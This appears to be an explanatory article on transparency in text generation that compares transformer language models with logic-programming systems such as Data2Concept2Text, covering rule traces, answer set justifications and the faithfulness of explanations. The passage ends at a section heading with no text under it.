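# Transparency in text generation: language models compared with symbolic rule-based systems

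## What are the two kinds of text generator, and what would make one transparent?

Transparency in text generation is the degree to which a person can find out how a computer program arrived at the words it produced. It matters most when someone acts on those words, such as a nurse reading an automatic summary of a baby's heart rate or an applicant reading why a bank refused a loan. Two different kinds of program can write such texts. A language model is a transformer, a type of neural network. Its developers train it on large amounts of text, and it writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. A symbolic system works by explicit rules and facts that a person can read. Language models write more fluently and on almost any subject, and they now dominate the field. Some researchers, many of them in logic programming, still build symbolic systems because these can list the rules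 behind a sentence.

### What to say and how to say it

Both kinds of program can do data-to-text generation, which turns structured data, such as a table or a time series, into a description in ordinary language. Gatt and Krahmer (2017), in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, define the task by its input, which is not exclusively language. For example, in March 2014 a Los Angeles Times program inserted the recorded time, place and strength of a small earthquake near Beverly Hills into a template and produced a report within three minutes.

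Any such program has to decide what to say and how to say it. It has to select content because data nearly always contain more than a reader wants. Gatt and Krahmer divide the work into six tasks: selecting content, ordering it, grouping it into sentences, choosing words, choosing how to refer to things, and building grammatical sentences. Their example is a heart-rate trace from neonatal intensive care. Most of the trace is uneventful, so the program picks out the few episodes of abnormally low heart rate, puts them in order, and then chooses words. A parent will need less technical detail than a doctor, which affects the choice of content as well as the wording.

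A summary can be wrong in content, such as when it leaves out a dangerous dip, or in wording, such as when it calls a steep dip "mild". Older systems often handled content and wording in separate modules, so an engineer could look for the fault in one place. A language model determines both in the same computation, so there is no separate module to inspect.

### How a transformer writes

A transformer goes through one cycle for each token, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. The program turns every token of the text so far into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation named attention mixes into a token's list some information from the tokens before it, in proportions that the layer works out afresh for each text, and a further operation then transforms each list separately. From the last list the network computes a score *z*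 for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The developer or user sets the temperature, *T*. Suppose that after "the heart rate" only three continuations had any real chance: "fell" with a score of 2, "dropped" with 1 and "rose" with 0. At *T* = 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At *T* = 0.5 they are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The program then samples, which means it draws one token at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the text and repeats the cycle. At *T* = 1, about one run in eleven would produce "rose", although the network gave "fell" the highest score.

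What a layer does depends on its weights, the numbers it multiplies its inputs by. Training sets these weights without anyone writing them by hand. It starts with random values and repeatedly adjusts them so that the network assigns a higher probability to the token that came next in the training text. Bertini, Dal Palù and colleagues (2025) note in *Data2Concept2Text* that language models often have hundreds of billions of weights, and they describe the result as a black box, a system whose outputs anyone can observe but whose internal steps a person cannot readily understand.

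Publishing a language model's weights does not by itself make the model transparent. Some developers do publish them, and anyone with the hardware can then repeat every multiplication that led to a sentence. But the weights have no labels to explain what they do. Whatever makes the network treat a heart rate of 60 beats a minute as low for a newborn is typically spread over a great many weights, which are also used to produce sentences about football. To find out whether the text mentions a dip because the data contained one or because reports of this type usually mention one, someone has to condense billions of operations into a few human concepts. The resulting explanation is a hypothesis about the network and needs to be tested.

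### How a logic program reaches a conclusion

A logic program is a symbolic system that consists of facts and if-then rules, from which an engine derives conclusions. Three lines are enough for a small one, which follows an example from Brewka, Eiter and Truszczyński (2011), in *Answer Set Programming at a Glance*:

```
power_on.
light_on :- power_on, not broken.
broken   :- lightning, not lightning_rod.
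```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". The lines therefore mean that the power is on, that the light is on if the power is on and the lamp is not broken, and that the lamp is broken if lightning has struck and there is no lightning rod. Here `not` means that the engine cannot derive what follows it from the program. Nothing in these lines establishes lightning, so the engine cannot derive `broken`, and it concludes `light_on`. If someone adds the fact `lightning.`, the engine derives `broken` and can no longer derive `light_on`. If they also add `lightning_rod.`, it concludes `light_on` again. Rules of this type handle exceptions, and exceptions to exceptions, without anyone rewriting the original rule.

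The rule trace records which rules the engine applied, in which order and to what. For the original program, it would contain the fact `power_on`, the failure to derive `broken`, and the rule for `light_on`. These are exactly the grounds for the program's conclusion, but they may still be wrong about the world. If lightning struck and nobody entered that fact, the trace would accurately show how the program concluded that the light was on, even though the lamp was dark.

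Two forms of logic programming recur in work on text generation. Prolog, a programming language, answers a query by searching for a proof. As Pereira and Warren (1980) describe in *Definite Clause Grammars for Language Analysis*, it looks for the first rule whose head (the part before "if") matches the goal, then works through that rule's conditions from left to right. If a condition fails, it goes back and tries the next matching rule. Given the query `light_on`, Prolog finds `power_on`, tries to prove `broken`, cannot because there is no lightning, and so answers yes.

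Answer set programming (ASP) starts from the whole program instead of a query. A grounder first replaces any variables with concrete names, and a solver then finds the answer sets, the sets of facts that the rules jointly justify. The lamp program has one answer set, containing `power_on` and `light_on`. The two rules `open :- not closed.` and `closed :- not open.` have two. If `closed` is assumed to be underivable, the first rule gives `open`, which blocks the second rule and confirms the assumption. Assuming that `open` is underivable gives `closed` in the same way. Prolog's search loops on these rules. As *Constraint Answer Set Programming without Grounding* (2018) explains, Prolog lets `not closed` succeed only when an attempt to prove `closed` fails, and here that attempt leads back to `open`.

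Lierler (2024), in *Historical Review of Variants of Informal Semantics for Logic Programs*, distinguishes Prolog from ASP by purpose. Prolog evaluates queries against a single intended model, whereas an ASP programmer writes rules so that each answer set corresponds to one solution of a problem. This difference affects what a person can read afterwards. A Prolog proof is a sequence of steps. An ASP solver searches with so much guessing and backtracking that few people would want to follow it, but every fact in an answer set must have a derivation from the rules, which a person can check.

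### Two things that go by the name "explanation"

Suppose a bank's program refuses a loan and another program writes, "We refused your application because your income is below the minimum." The sentence explains the decision, but not why the second program mentioned income and left out two missed payments, or why it used "refused" instead of "could not approve". Answering those questions would explain the text. A system can be good at one kind of explanation and bad at the other. Bertini and colleagues provide both in one system, which turns figures on scientific publications into sentences and keeps, next to each sentence, a tree with the names of the rules that shaped it.

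Both senses are relevant when a language model justifies its own answer, either in a chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before the final answer) or after the answer. The justification discusses the question and also appears to describe how the network reached its answer. Separate evidence is needed to establish whether it does.

### Faithful, plausible, controllable

A system is interpretable by design if a person can follow how it works without a second tool to explain it. In *An xAI Approach for Data-to-Text Processing with ASP*, Dal Palù, Dovier and Formisano (2023) claim that the core of a program that describes time series is interpretable in this way. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate process, usually after the system has produced its output.

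Neither label determines whether an explanation is true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the output. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) explicitly requires that the reasons in a faithful explanation contributed to the result. An explanation can have either quality without the other. A text generator trained on explanations that people wrote will learn to produce convincing ones, but nothing in that training requires them to reflect how it reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, and believes that the explanation gives the real reasons for the prediction.

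They argue that human approval therefore cannot measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. They also argue that better user performance with explanations is not evidence of faithfulness, and imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better with this tool, even though its highlights have nothing to do with how the model worked.

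Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, for example by deleting the words that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary between tasks and models. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. At a minimum, a test must be able to give a negative result. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes methods that gave the same explanation after researchers replaced a network's weights with random numbers, so the explanations revealed nothing about the network. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass every test, because explanations simplify and so lose information. They call for judging faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no.

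They are just as wary of interpretability by design, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends over post hoc explanation, and treat it as a claim that needs checking. Many researchers once read a transformer's attention proportions as a direct view of its reasoning, until later studies cast doubt on that. A rule trace is more reliable because the recorded rules are the ones the engine executed, but it covers only the part of a system that runs on rules. In the program of Dal Palù and colleagues, ASP rules select and organise the descriptions, while a Python script prepares the input and turns the result into sentences. Anyone can read the script, but the ASP rules do not explain what it does.

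A system is controllable to the extent that a person can deliberately change a chosen feature of its output. For example, Dal Palù and colleagues' program includes a number, called the verbosity, that limits how many descriptions it may use for a series. Controllability is separate from transparency because a person can control a system without understanding it, as people do every day when they steer language models with written instructions without knowing how the instructions take effect.

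### From grammar rules to neural networks

Alain Colmerauer and Robert Kowalski came up with the idea of writing a grammar as a logic program in the 1970s. Pereira and Warren described it in full in 1980 under the name definite clause grammar. A rule such as `sentence --> noun_phrase, verb_phrase.` becomes an ordinary Prolog clause, and Prolog analyses a sentence by proving that it follows from the grammar. The rules can also include extra information, such as that a singular noun needs a singular verb, and can build a tree representing the sentence's meaning during the proof. Pereira and Warren focused on analysing language, but such a grammar can also run in reverse to produce sentences.

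Soon afterwards, Karen Kukich built Ana, a program that wrote the opening paragraphs of a stock market report from a day's real Dow Jones figures (Kukich 1983, *Design of a Knowledge-Based Report Generator*). One module computed facts from the figures. A second, with 120 rules, inferred messages worth reporting. For example, it classed the market as "mixed" if the Dow closed up but more shares fell than rose. A third, with 16 rules, put the messages in order, and a fourth, with 109 rules and a dictionary of 519 phrases, wrote the text. For 12 January 1983, Ana wrote that the Dow "surrendered a 16.28 gain", which a reader can easily check by subtracting the previous day's close, 1083.79, from the index at 2.30 p.m., 1100.07.

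Ana was not fully predictable. Some rules compared a random number with a setting between 1 and 11, so that a setting of 8 gave a sentence form an 80 per cent chance when its other conditions held. Two runs on the same data, with different settings, produced differently worded reports. Chance is therefore not unique to language models, but in Ana a reader could see which rule used it and for what. The program's limits were also clear. It covered six of the roughly forty types of message that Kukich found in human reports, and it could report that Eastman Kodak's shares had risen but not that the company had announced a new film.

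*Automatic generation of textual summaries from neonatal intensive care data* (Portet, Reiter, Gatt and colleagues, 2009) describes BT-45, a prototype that applied the approach to medicine. It summarised about 45 minutes of a baby's physiological signals, together with events such as drug doses and changes to equipment settings. BT-45 combined signal processing, medical reasoning and language generation. It also needed an ontology, a structured catalogue of medical concepts. Human experts had to develop the ontology, and it tied the system to its field.

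By then, statistical methods, which learn from examples how data and wording correspond, had begun to replace handwritten rules. Neural networks, including transformers, followed. *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (Osuji, Castro Ferreira and Davis, 2024) covers 90 studies from 2017 to 2022. According to the review, the older systems are faithful to their input by design, but they need new templates for each new domain and sound less natural. Neural systems learn from data and write fluently, but their characteristic errors are hallucination (adding content that the input does not support) and omission (leaving out content that the text should have stated).

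## How does a logic program turn data into a sentence?

Like Kukich's Ana, Data2Concept2Text describes data with rules and contains no neural network. Researchers at the universities of Parma and Udine began publishing parts of it in 2023 and described the whole system in 2025. The first half, Data2Concept, runs mainly on ASP and turns a series of numbers into concepts, which are structured statements such as "a valley from here to there, this deep". The second half is a Prolog program that turns a concept into an English or Italian sentence. Bertini, Dal Palù and colleagues introduced it in *Concept2Text* (2024).

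### Fitting shapes to a series

The input to Data2Concept is a time series, such as five years of Google Trends figures on how often people searched for "concert". A Python script rescales the figures to run from 0 to 1 and divides the time axis into $n = 2^{\ell}$ equal zones, so setting $\ell = 4$ gives 16 zones.

The script then fits simple shapes to every unbroken run of zones, from single zones up to the whole series. Dal Palù and colleagues programmed four shapes: a straight line, two joined segments (which can form a valley or a peak), a tooth with a flat top or bottom, and a sine wave. Each has two to five adjustable numbers, which the script sets by least squares, choosing the values that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data. A shape fitted to a particular run is called a "description". Sixteen zones contain 16 × 17 / 2 = 136 runs, so the three shapes used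 in the team's tests gave 408 candidate descriptions. Thirty-two zones gave 1,584.

For each description *d* and each zone *i*, the script computes an error, Err(*d*,*i*). It squares the gap between the curve and each data point in the zone, averages the squares and takes the square root. An error of 0.1 means the curve typically misses the data by a tenth of the chart's height. The error is infinite for zones outside the run that the description covers.

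An ASP program now chooses among the candidates. Its main setting is the verbosity, *v*. It looks for a set $D_v$ of *v* descriptions that do not overlap and that represent the series with the least total error:

$$\min_{D_v} \sum_{d \in D_v} \sum_{i \in Z_d} \mathrm{Err}(d,i)$$

Here $Z_d$ is the set of zones that *d* covers. Every description must also cover at least $n/2^v$ zones. With 16 zones and a verbosity of 2, each description must cover at least four, which keeps a short text from using one of its two descriptions for a single spike. At a verbosity of 4, the minimum falls to one zone. The program solves the problem for *v* = 1, then for *v* = 2, and so on up to the limit the user sets. The solver accepts a set as the best only after ruling out every better one.

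Printing $D_1$ and $D_5$ one after the other would produce a flat list with repetitions. A second ASP program therefore picks a summary and some details from the sets the first program found. For the summary, it takes the smallest set whose error stays below 0.15 in every zone. An irregular series needs more descriptions than one with a single clear shape, which may need only one.

The program can choose at most *v* details, from any of the sets $D_1$ to $D_v$. A finer description that overlaps a coarser one must lower the error by more than 0.02 in at least one zone they share. If the summary's error is 0.12 in some zone, the program rejects a candidate with an error of 0.11 there that does no better elsewhere, but allows one with an error of 0.05. It also rejects a detail if finer details already cover all of its zones, because the text would then describe the same stretch twice. From the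 remaining combinations, it selects the one with the largest total improvement. To calculate this total, it adds up the difference between the worst and the best error in each zone that a detail covers, and subtracts a small penalty for every detail overlapping in the same zone.

Splitting the work between two programs keeps it manageable. At a verbosity of 5, the second program has at most 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 candidates (Dal Palù and colleagues' formula gives 10), whereas a single program that decided everything at once would have thousands of choices. But the details it selects are the best of those 15, not necessarily the best of all 408. The paper's "proven optimal solutions" are optimal for each step separately.

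Tests on two Google Trends series showed that finer zones improve the fit but take more time. The candidate count for 8 zones comes from the formula above, and the other figures come from Dal Palù and colleagues.

| Zones | Candidate descriptions | Total time on a laptop | Remaining error, "concert" | Remaining error, "microsoft teams" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 108 | a couple of seconds | 0.048 | 0.043 |
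| 16 | 408 | about 30 seconds | 0.041 | 0.030 |
| 32 | 1,584 | about 2 minutes | 0.036 | 0.024 |

About 80 per cent of the time went on fitting curves rather than on the logic. For "microsoft teams", the run with 32 zones found a valley and a drop at the end of the series, while the run with 16 zones found only one mild decrease. The team still recommended 16 zones as a compromise.

### From an angle to an adjective

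A third ASP program describes the chosen curves in qualitative terms. It does no optimisation and has exactly one answer set. Each shape has its own rules. For two joined segments, the rules use the angle between them, called the aperture *A*, and a second angle, *N*, which gives the direction in which the corner points. An aperture of 180 degrees is a straight line, a smaller one forms a valley, and a larger one forms a peak.

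Take a valley with an aperture of 100 degrees and *N* = 90. The valley rule first tests whether the aperture differs from 180 by at least 30 degrees, since anything flatter is hardly a valley. Here the difference is 80. It then tests whether *N* + *A*/2 lies between 10 and 170, which excludes shapes that lean too far to one side. Here the sum is 140, so the shape passes. To find the adjective, the rule computes *V* = 180 − *A* = 80 and compares 6*V* with multiples of 180:

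| Value of 6*V* | Label |
|---|---|
| below 180 | very smooth |
| from 180 to below 360 | smooth |
| from 360 to below 540 | rather smooth |

Since 6 × 80 = 480, the valley is "rather smooth". The program multiplies by six to avoid fractions, because ASP works with whole numbers. The sample texts also use labels for steeper valleys, such as "rather sharp" and "very sharp". At an aperture of 91 degrees the valley would still be "rather smooth", but at 90 degrees it would get the next steeper label. A person chose that boundary, and anyone who disagrees with it can find the line in the program and change it.

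Reading the rule also shows that no valley can be labelled "very smooth". That label requires 6*V* to be below 180, but the flatness test admits only valleys with *V* of at least 30, so 6*V* is always at least 180. The mistake does no harm here, and the label may still be useful for other shapes. A person would have to run experiments to find a comparable gap in a language model's vocabulary.

The third program also puts the descriptions in chronological order and records how each relates to the next, for instance whether it follows immediately or after a gap. In the 2023 version, a Python script then joined ready-made strings. The summary for "concert" reports "a very deep valley" between 0.42 and 0.69 on the time axis, and the details include a steep increase that reaches 0.99 at position 0.75, or three years and nine months into the five-year period.

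After that increase, the same text has a valley "reaching a value of 0.45" and finally a peak "reaching a value of 0.39", which is lower than the valley. The program seems to print the height of the curve where its run of zones ends, instead of the height at the bottom of the valley or the top of the peak. This would explain why, in the samples for "concert" and "blockchain", every position that follows a phrase of this kind is a multiple of one sixteenth (0.69 is 11/16, 0.81 is 13/16), and therefore a boundary between zones. A reader with only the sentence would take the number for the extreme value.

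In the "blockchain" texts, raising the verbosity from 3 to 5 changes the details but not the summary. At 3, the details begin with one steep drop. At 4, the program describes that stretch as a very steep decrease and then a steep drop. At 5, the closing "sharp peak" becomes a very sharp peak followed by a very steep decrease. Raising the verbosity replaces some descriptions as well as adding new ones because the program solves the whole selection problem again for each value.

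Dal Palù, Dovier and Formisano's earlier design, in *Towards explainable data-to-text generation* (2023), worked from the bottom up. It fitted chains of straight segments to the data and used ASP rules to merge neighbouring ones, so that a rise followed by a fall became a peak. Each description had two scores out of 100. Relevance measured how much of the chart's height the shape spanned. Accuracy started at 100 minus the fitting error, and rules lowered it when a merge ignored part of the data. For example, a long fall could absorb a short rise just before it, but the merged description lost 20 points if the fall was only five times the size of the rise.

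The earlier version summarised the "concert" series as constant, with an accuracy of 69, and mentioned the deep valley only in the details. The later version made the valley its summary. Both programs can list the rules and scores behind their choice, but they select different main points because their rules differ. The earlier rules favour shapes that cover much of the chart, while the later ones set a maximum error for every zone.

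### Rewriting a tree in six stages

Concept2Text takes over once there is a concept to express. It represents the concept as a tree, whose nodes stand for classes of things, relations between them, and attributes. Bertini and colleagues' main example is a course whose student numbers rose from 87 to 125 between 2022 and 2024. Simplified, the tree looks like this:

```
interval       range 2022-2024, unit: year
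student        plural
  of           course, singular
    named      computational logics
  increase     strength 60 out of 100
    measure    from 87 to 125, unit: unit
```

The researchers wrote this tree by hand. According to the slides of Bertini and colleagues' 2024 talk on *Concept2Text*, a program that builds such trees from a general network of concepts was still future work, because it would have to decide which relations to mention and in what order. The strength of 60 is also an input, and it later determines whether the text describes the increase as slight or pronounced. The numbers rose by 44 per cent, but nothing in the tree derives the 60 from that increase.

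Every rewriting rule has the same form:

```
rule(Lang, Type, Name, Tree, RewTree)
```

`Lang` is the language, `Type` is the stage the rule belongs to, and `Name` is the rule's identifier. `Tree` is the piece of tree the rule applies to, and `RewTree` is its replacement, usually given as a list of equivalent alternatives. A rule fires when its pattern occurs below a node, and it then rebuilds everything below that node.

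Two rules handle the interval in the example. The rule `equiv_interval` matches an interval with a numerical range and a unit. If the program's common knowledge includes the fact that a year is a kind of time, the rule builds "interval of time" and moves the range into a separate "measure" node. (A further equivalence could turn "interval of time" into "period".) The rule `measure_range` then splits the range in that node into a starting point, 2022, and an end point, 2024. This removes the range from the tree, so neither rule can fire again on the result.

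Within a stage, the program starts at the root and works down the tree level by level, applying the stage's rules at each node until none fits. It repeats this pass over the whole tree until a pass changes nothing. The stage can end only if the rules eventually stop applying. If one rule rewrote "increase" as "growth" and another rewrote "growth" as "increase", the program would run forever. In *Collaborative Neural-Symbolic Rule Generation for Explainable Data-to-Text Systems* (2026), where language models draft additional rules for the system, Simonazzi and Dal Palù warn developers to watch for such cycles.

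Bertini and colleagues considered Pereira and Warren's definite clause grammars for this task. But these grammars describe which trees are well formed, and the team needed rules that change one tree into another. They also wanted to control which of several equivalent wordings the program picks, rather than leave the choice to Prolog's fixed search order.

They publish the intermediate trees for one complete run on the student example, which produces a sentence beginning "There has been a pronounced growth of students". The program builds the sentence as follows.

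1. Equivalent concepts. The rules replace the concept with another of the same meaning. In this run, "students increased" becomes "there was an increase of students", the range from 87 to 125 becomes a start and an end, and the interval becomes a starting year plus a duration of two years.
2. Concept2Structure. The program groups the nodes into phrases and marks each as a noun phrase, a verb phrase or a prepositional phrase. Each phrase gets empty slots for gender and number.
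3. Structure2Grammar. The rules exchange classes for word stems in the target language. "Increase" becomes "growth", and the relations become "of", "from" and "to".
4. Coordination. The program fills the empty slots by unification, Prolog's operation for making two expressions identical by giving values to their unknowns. "Growth" is singular, so the verb becomes singular too.
5. Inflection and sorting. A dictionary supplies the forms "students" and "has been", the strength of 60 becomes "pronounced", and the program puts the words of each phrase in order.
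6. Syntax. The program reads the words off the tree as a list and corrects neighbouring pairs, so that "a increase" would become "an increase" and the Italian "in il" becomes "nel".

Stages 1, 2 and 4 are essentially the same for all languages, so a developer adding a language writes new rules only for the other three. The fourth stage also completes work that earlier stages had to postpone. For instance, a relative clause has to agree with its noun, but the program may build the clause before it has determined the noun's gender and number. In that case it leaves a note in the tree, and the coordination rules act on the note once all the phrases exist.

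### Word order as a set of constraints

Languages allow too many combinations of words for anyone to list every correct order. The fifth stage therefore treats word order as a constraint satisfaction problem, a problem in which a solver has to find values for some unknowns that meet a list of conditions. The unknowns are the positions of the words in a phrase. In Simonazzi and Dal Palù's example they are the positions of an article, an adjective and a noun, each between 1 and 3. The English conditions are

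$$V_{art} < V_{adj}, \qquad V_{adj} < V_{noun}$$

and the only solution is 1, 2, 3, as in "a pronounced growth". For Italian the conditions are $V_{art} < V_{noun}$ and $V_{noun} < V_{adj}$. They put the adjective last, and one of the Italian sentences about the students has exactly this order, "un incremento deciso".

Each condition concerns only two kinds of word, so a developer can add a condition without changing the others. But together the conditions must rule out every wrong word order. If the English list required only that the article and the adjective come before the noun, it would also allow "pronounced a growth". Bertini and colleagues found that solving the problem was easy but getting the conditions right took careful tuning.

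### A wrong year in the published example

Bertini and colleagues publish the stages that produce a sentence ending "from the year 2024 and during the next 2 years". The input covers 2022 to 2024, so the sentence places the growth in the wrong period. The error is already in the tree produced by the first stage, which has 2024 as the starting year and two years as the duration. Some rule evidently took the last year of the range as the first, and the five later stages carried the error into a grammatical sentence. Another sentence in the same paper has the same construction with the correct year, 2022, so a correct version of the rule existed at some point.

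This matters for the researchers' claim that the variants preserve meaning "perfectly". They argue that each rule exchanges an expression for an equivalent one, and that a chain of equivalences is itself an equivalence. This holds if every rule in the chain is correct, but the system doesn't test whether two expressions are equivalent, so the person writing the rule has to judge that. The intermediate trees do make the fault easy to locate, because anyone can compare the input with the first rewritten tree and see where the year changed.

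### How the program records its rules

While Concept2Text rewrites a tree, it builds a second tree of the same shape. Each node of the second tree holds the names of the rules that the program applied at the matching node of the first, or the word `nop` if it applied none. For the two interval rules, the result of one pass would look roughly like this:

```
Rewritten tree              Tree of rule names
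root                        equiv_interval
  definite_time             measure_range
    interval of time        nop
    start: 2022             nop
      end: 2024             nop
```

The rule trace is a list of these trees, one for each pass through each stage. (According to the paper, the names are in the rewritten tree itself, but the code stores them in the second tree.) To find out why a sentence contains "from 2022 to 2024", a reader looks up the node for that phrase, finds `measure_range`, and opens the rule of that name. The entries are currently just identifiers, which may mean little to anyone who did not write the rules, but Bertini and colleagues say the program could store fuller information in the same place.

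Dal Palù and colleagues do not describe such a tree for the ASP half. For that half, a reader has to check the answer set against the rules, using the fitted curves, the error in each zone and the thresholds.

### Thousands of versions of one sentence

When a rule offers several equivalent alternatives, Concept2Text picks one at random. If possible, it avoids the alternative it picked the last time the same rule fired, so that a long sentence does not use the same construction twice. Repeated runs on one concept therefore give different sentences. The student example produced more than 500 distinct sentences in English and more than 500 in Italian. In one, which opens with a time interval, the students "significantly increased", and another opens with "There has been a pronounced growth". The English samples all count the students in "units" because that is the unit of measure given in the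 tree.

For a larger test, Bertini and colleagues wrote a concept for the first sentence of a conference's call for papers, including where and when the conference would take place. They collected over 13,000 different English sentences and over 3,200 Italian ones without trying to find them all. No rule had more than four alternatives, but the numbers of alternatives multiply across rules. Seven rules with four alternatives each would allow 16,384 combinations if they fired independently.

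These figures measure how many sentences differ from each other, not how many are correct. The researchers examined the effect of each rule separately and read some of the finished sentences, which all seemed well formed to them. They did not publish an error rate or ask other readers to judge the sentences. They explain that they could not check everything because the interactions among rules grow exponentially and a person can follow them fully only for one run at a time. The wrong year in the student example suggests that a sample could miss errors of meaning in particular, because that sentence is as grammatical as the correct ones.

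### The two halves together

Bertini and colleagues also ran the complete pipeline on the number of papers about explainable AI listed in the Scopus database for each year from 2014 to 2023: 0, 2, 0, 7, 84, 217, 428, 816, 1,266 and 1,905. In one output, the program describes the publications as having "exponentially grown in an important way", from 0 to 1,905, and adds that they were steady from 2014 to 2017. After each statement it prints "[excellent accuracy]". As in the earlier ASP design, it computes a score between 0 and 100, which it then translates into the adjective in this label.

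The numbers in the sentence are right, as a reader can check against the series. The word "exponentially" is more doubtful. In exponential growth, each year's figure is the same multiple of the one before, but here the multiple falls steadily, from about 2.6 between 2018 and 2019 to 1.5 between 2022 and 2023. The label means that the concept fits the data closely by the program's own measure. A different curve might fit better, but the program tries only the shapes its developers gave it. The four shapes of 2023 did not include an exponential curve, so the team must have added one since. In the design of Dal Palù and colleagues, adding a curve takes a new fitting function and new rules for describing it in words.

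## Does the record of applied rules explain the text to a person?

Bertini and colleagues call their system explainable because it records the rules it applies. A reader can use this record to find out which rule put a word into the text. The record does not show, for example, why the rule's author chose one numerical threshold over another.

### What the record establishes and where it stops

A reader can confirm that the recorded rules caused the text by changing a rule and running the program again. The "rather smooth" valley in the earlier example had a value of 480. If the reader moves the boundary between "smooth" and "rather smooth" from 360 to 500, the same valley is described as "smooth". This test is more direct than deleting words from a neural network's input, because the supposed cause is a line of code that anyone can edit.

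The choice of 360 is harder to account for. In the code of Dal Palù and colleagues, the line that requires a valley to differ from a straight line by at least 30 degrees has the comment "not too flat". This explains the purpose of the limit, but not why it is 30 rather than 20 or 40. The limits of 0.15 on a summary's error and 0.02 on a detail's improvement are also defaults without a stated reason. Dal Palù and colleagues can measure the gap between a curve and the data, but they describe the error from turning numbers into words as not easily measurable. Their remedy is to have a person inspect the code.

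This problem predates the current interest in explainable AI. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) cite a 1983 paper by William Clancey about MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on antimicrobial drugs. Clancey questioned whether a flat collection of if-then rules was enough for people who had not written the rules but wanted to modify them or teach from them.

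The record also doesn't show which wording the program chose at random. Bertini and colleagues print a second English version of the sentence quoted earlier about papers on explainable AI. In the first, publications have "exponentially grown", and in the second "there has been an important exponential growth". The program drew one alternative at random from a list, and the stored rule name is the same whichever it drew. There is no further reason for the choice, though a reader might suspect a difference in emphasis. Someone did have a reason, good or bad, for the 30 degrees, but did not write it down.

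### Exponential growth with "excellent accuracy"

Both versions are labelled "excellent accuracy", although the papers' yearly growth factor falls instead of staying constant. Bertini and colleagues do not print the curve their system used, so the last two columns of the table contain curves fitted for comparison. The exponential curve is the least-squares fit, with a factor of 1.65. The power curve is 1,905 × (*t*/9)^3.5, where *t* is the number of years since 2014.

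| Year | Papers | Growth factor | Exponential curve | Power curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0 | | 22 | 0 |
| 2015 | 2 | | 36 | 1 |
| 2016 | 0 | | 59 | 10 |
| 2017 | 7 | | 97 | 41 |
| 2018 | 84 | 12.0 | 161 | 111 |
| 2019 | 217 | 2.6 | 265 | 243 |
| 2020 | 428 | 2.0 | 437 | 461 |
| 2021 | 816 | 1.9 | 721 | 790 |
| 2022 | 1,266 | 1.6 | 1,190 | 1,261 |
| 2023 | 1,905 | 1.5 | 1,964 | 1,905 |

The exponential curve typically misses by 63 papers, about 3 per cent of the chart's height, so a high score for accuracy is reasonable. But the power curve, which also has two adjustable numbers, typically misses by only 21, and its growth factor falls over time, as the real one did. The choice of curve matters for forecasting, because after one more year the exponential curve reaches about 3,240 papers and the power curve about 2,750.

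The same output describes publications from 2014 to 2017 as "significantly steady", again with excellent accuracy. Strictly, this contradicts the description of exponential growth, which is never steady, and the fitted exponential more than quadruples over those years. Both descriptions are still close to the data on the scale of the whole chart, because a rise from 0 to 7 is nearly flat on an axis that goes up to 1,905.

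With a rule trace, the reader could follow the word "exponentially" back to the rule and the curve behind it, and would know exactly what to dispute. The reader would still have to think of the alternative curve, fit it and compare the errors, as in the table.

### Why answer sets need their own explanations

A Prolog proof can serve as an explanation as it stands. However, according to *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2020), the methods most ASP solvers use do not match how people perceive reasoning. A complete log of the search would be accurate but would consist largely of abandoned guesses. The answer set does not explain the result either, because it is only a list of facts.

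Explanation tools for answer set programming (ASP) build a justification, usually a tree. The conclusion is at the top, and below each fact are the conditions of a rule that supports it. Many tools build the tree after the solver has finished, which makes it a post hoc explanation. The tree can correctly describe why the conclusion follows from the rules, even though it does not describe how the solver found it.

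Take a bank that approves an application unless something flags it:

```
approved :- application, not flagged.
flagged  :- missed_payment, not settled.
flagged  :- false_address.

application.   missed_payment.   settled.
```

A missed payment flags the application unless the customer has settled it, and a false address always flags it. The only answer set contains the three facts and `approved`. To justify `approved`, a tool can cite `application` as a fact, but it also has to justify `not flagged` by showing that every rule that could have produced `flagged` fails.

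The system of Arias and colleagues, s(CASP), does this with "dual" rules, which its compiler derives from the original ones. For this program they are, in simplified notation:

```
not flagged   :- not flagged_1, not flagged_2.
not flagged_1 :- not missed_payment.
not flagged_1 :- missed_payment, settled.
not flagged_2 :- not false_address.
```

One failed condition is enough to defeat a rule, but the program must defeat both rules. The third line repeats `missed_payment` so that it does not overlap with the second, which spares s(CASP) some redundant search. The system can print its proof in English, using a standard phrase for every `not`. For this program, the tree would look roughly like this:

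```
the application is approved, because
    there is an application, and
    there is no evidence that it is flagged, because
        rule 1 does not apply, because
            there is a missed payment, and
            the customer has settled it, and
        rule 2 does not apply, because
            there is no evidence of a false address.
```

The phrase "there is no evidence" is appropriate because a false address that nobody entered would leave the tree unchanged, like the unrecorded lightning strike in the lamp example.

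Some justifications are circular. In an example used by Arias and colleagues, Bob goes to the opera on any day he is not at home, and stays at home on any day he is not at the opera. He always stays at home on Mondays. If he goes on a Tuesday, he goes because he is not at home, and he is not at home because he goes. The system breaks the circle with the line "it is assumed that Bob goes to the opera". There is no further reason to give, because the program equally permits him to stay at home that day. *Justifications for Logic Programs under Answer Set Semantics* (2008) had already introduced such assumptions for facts that come from guessing.

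### What the tools leave out

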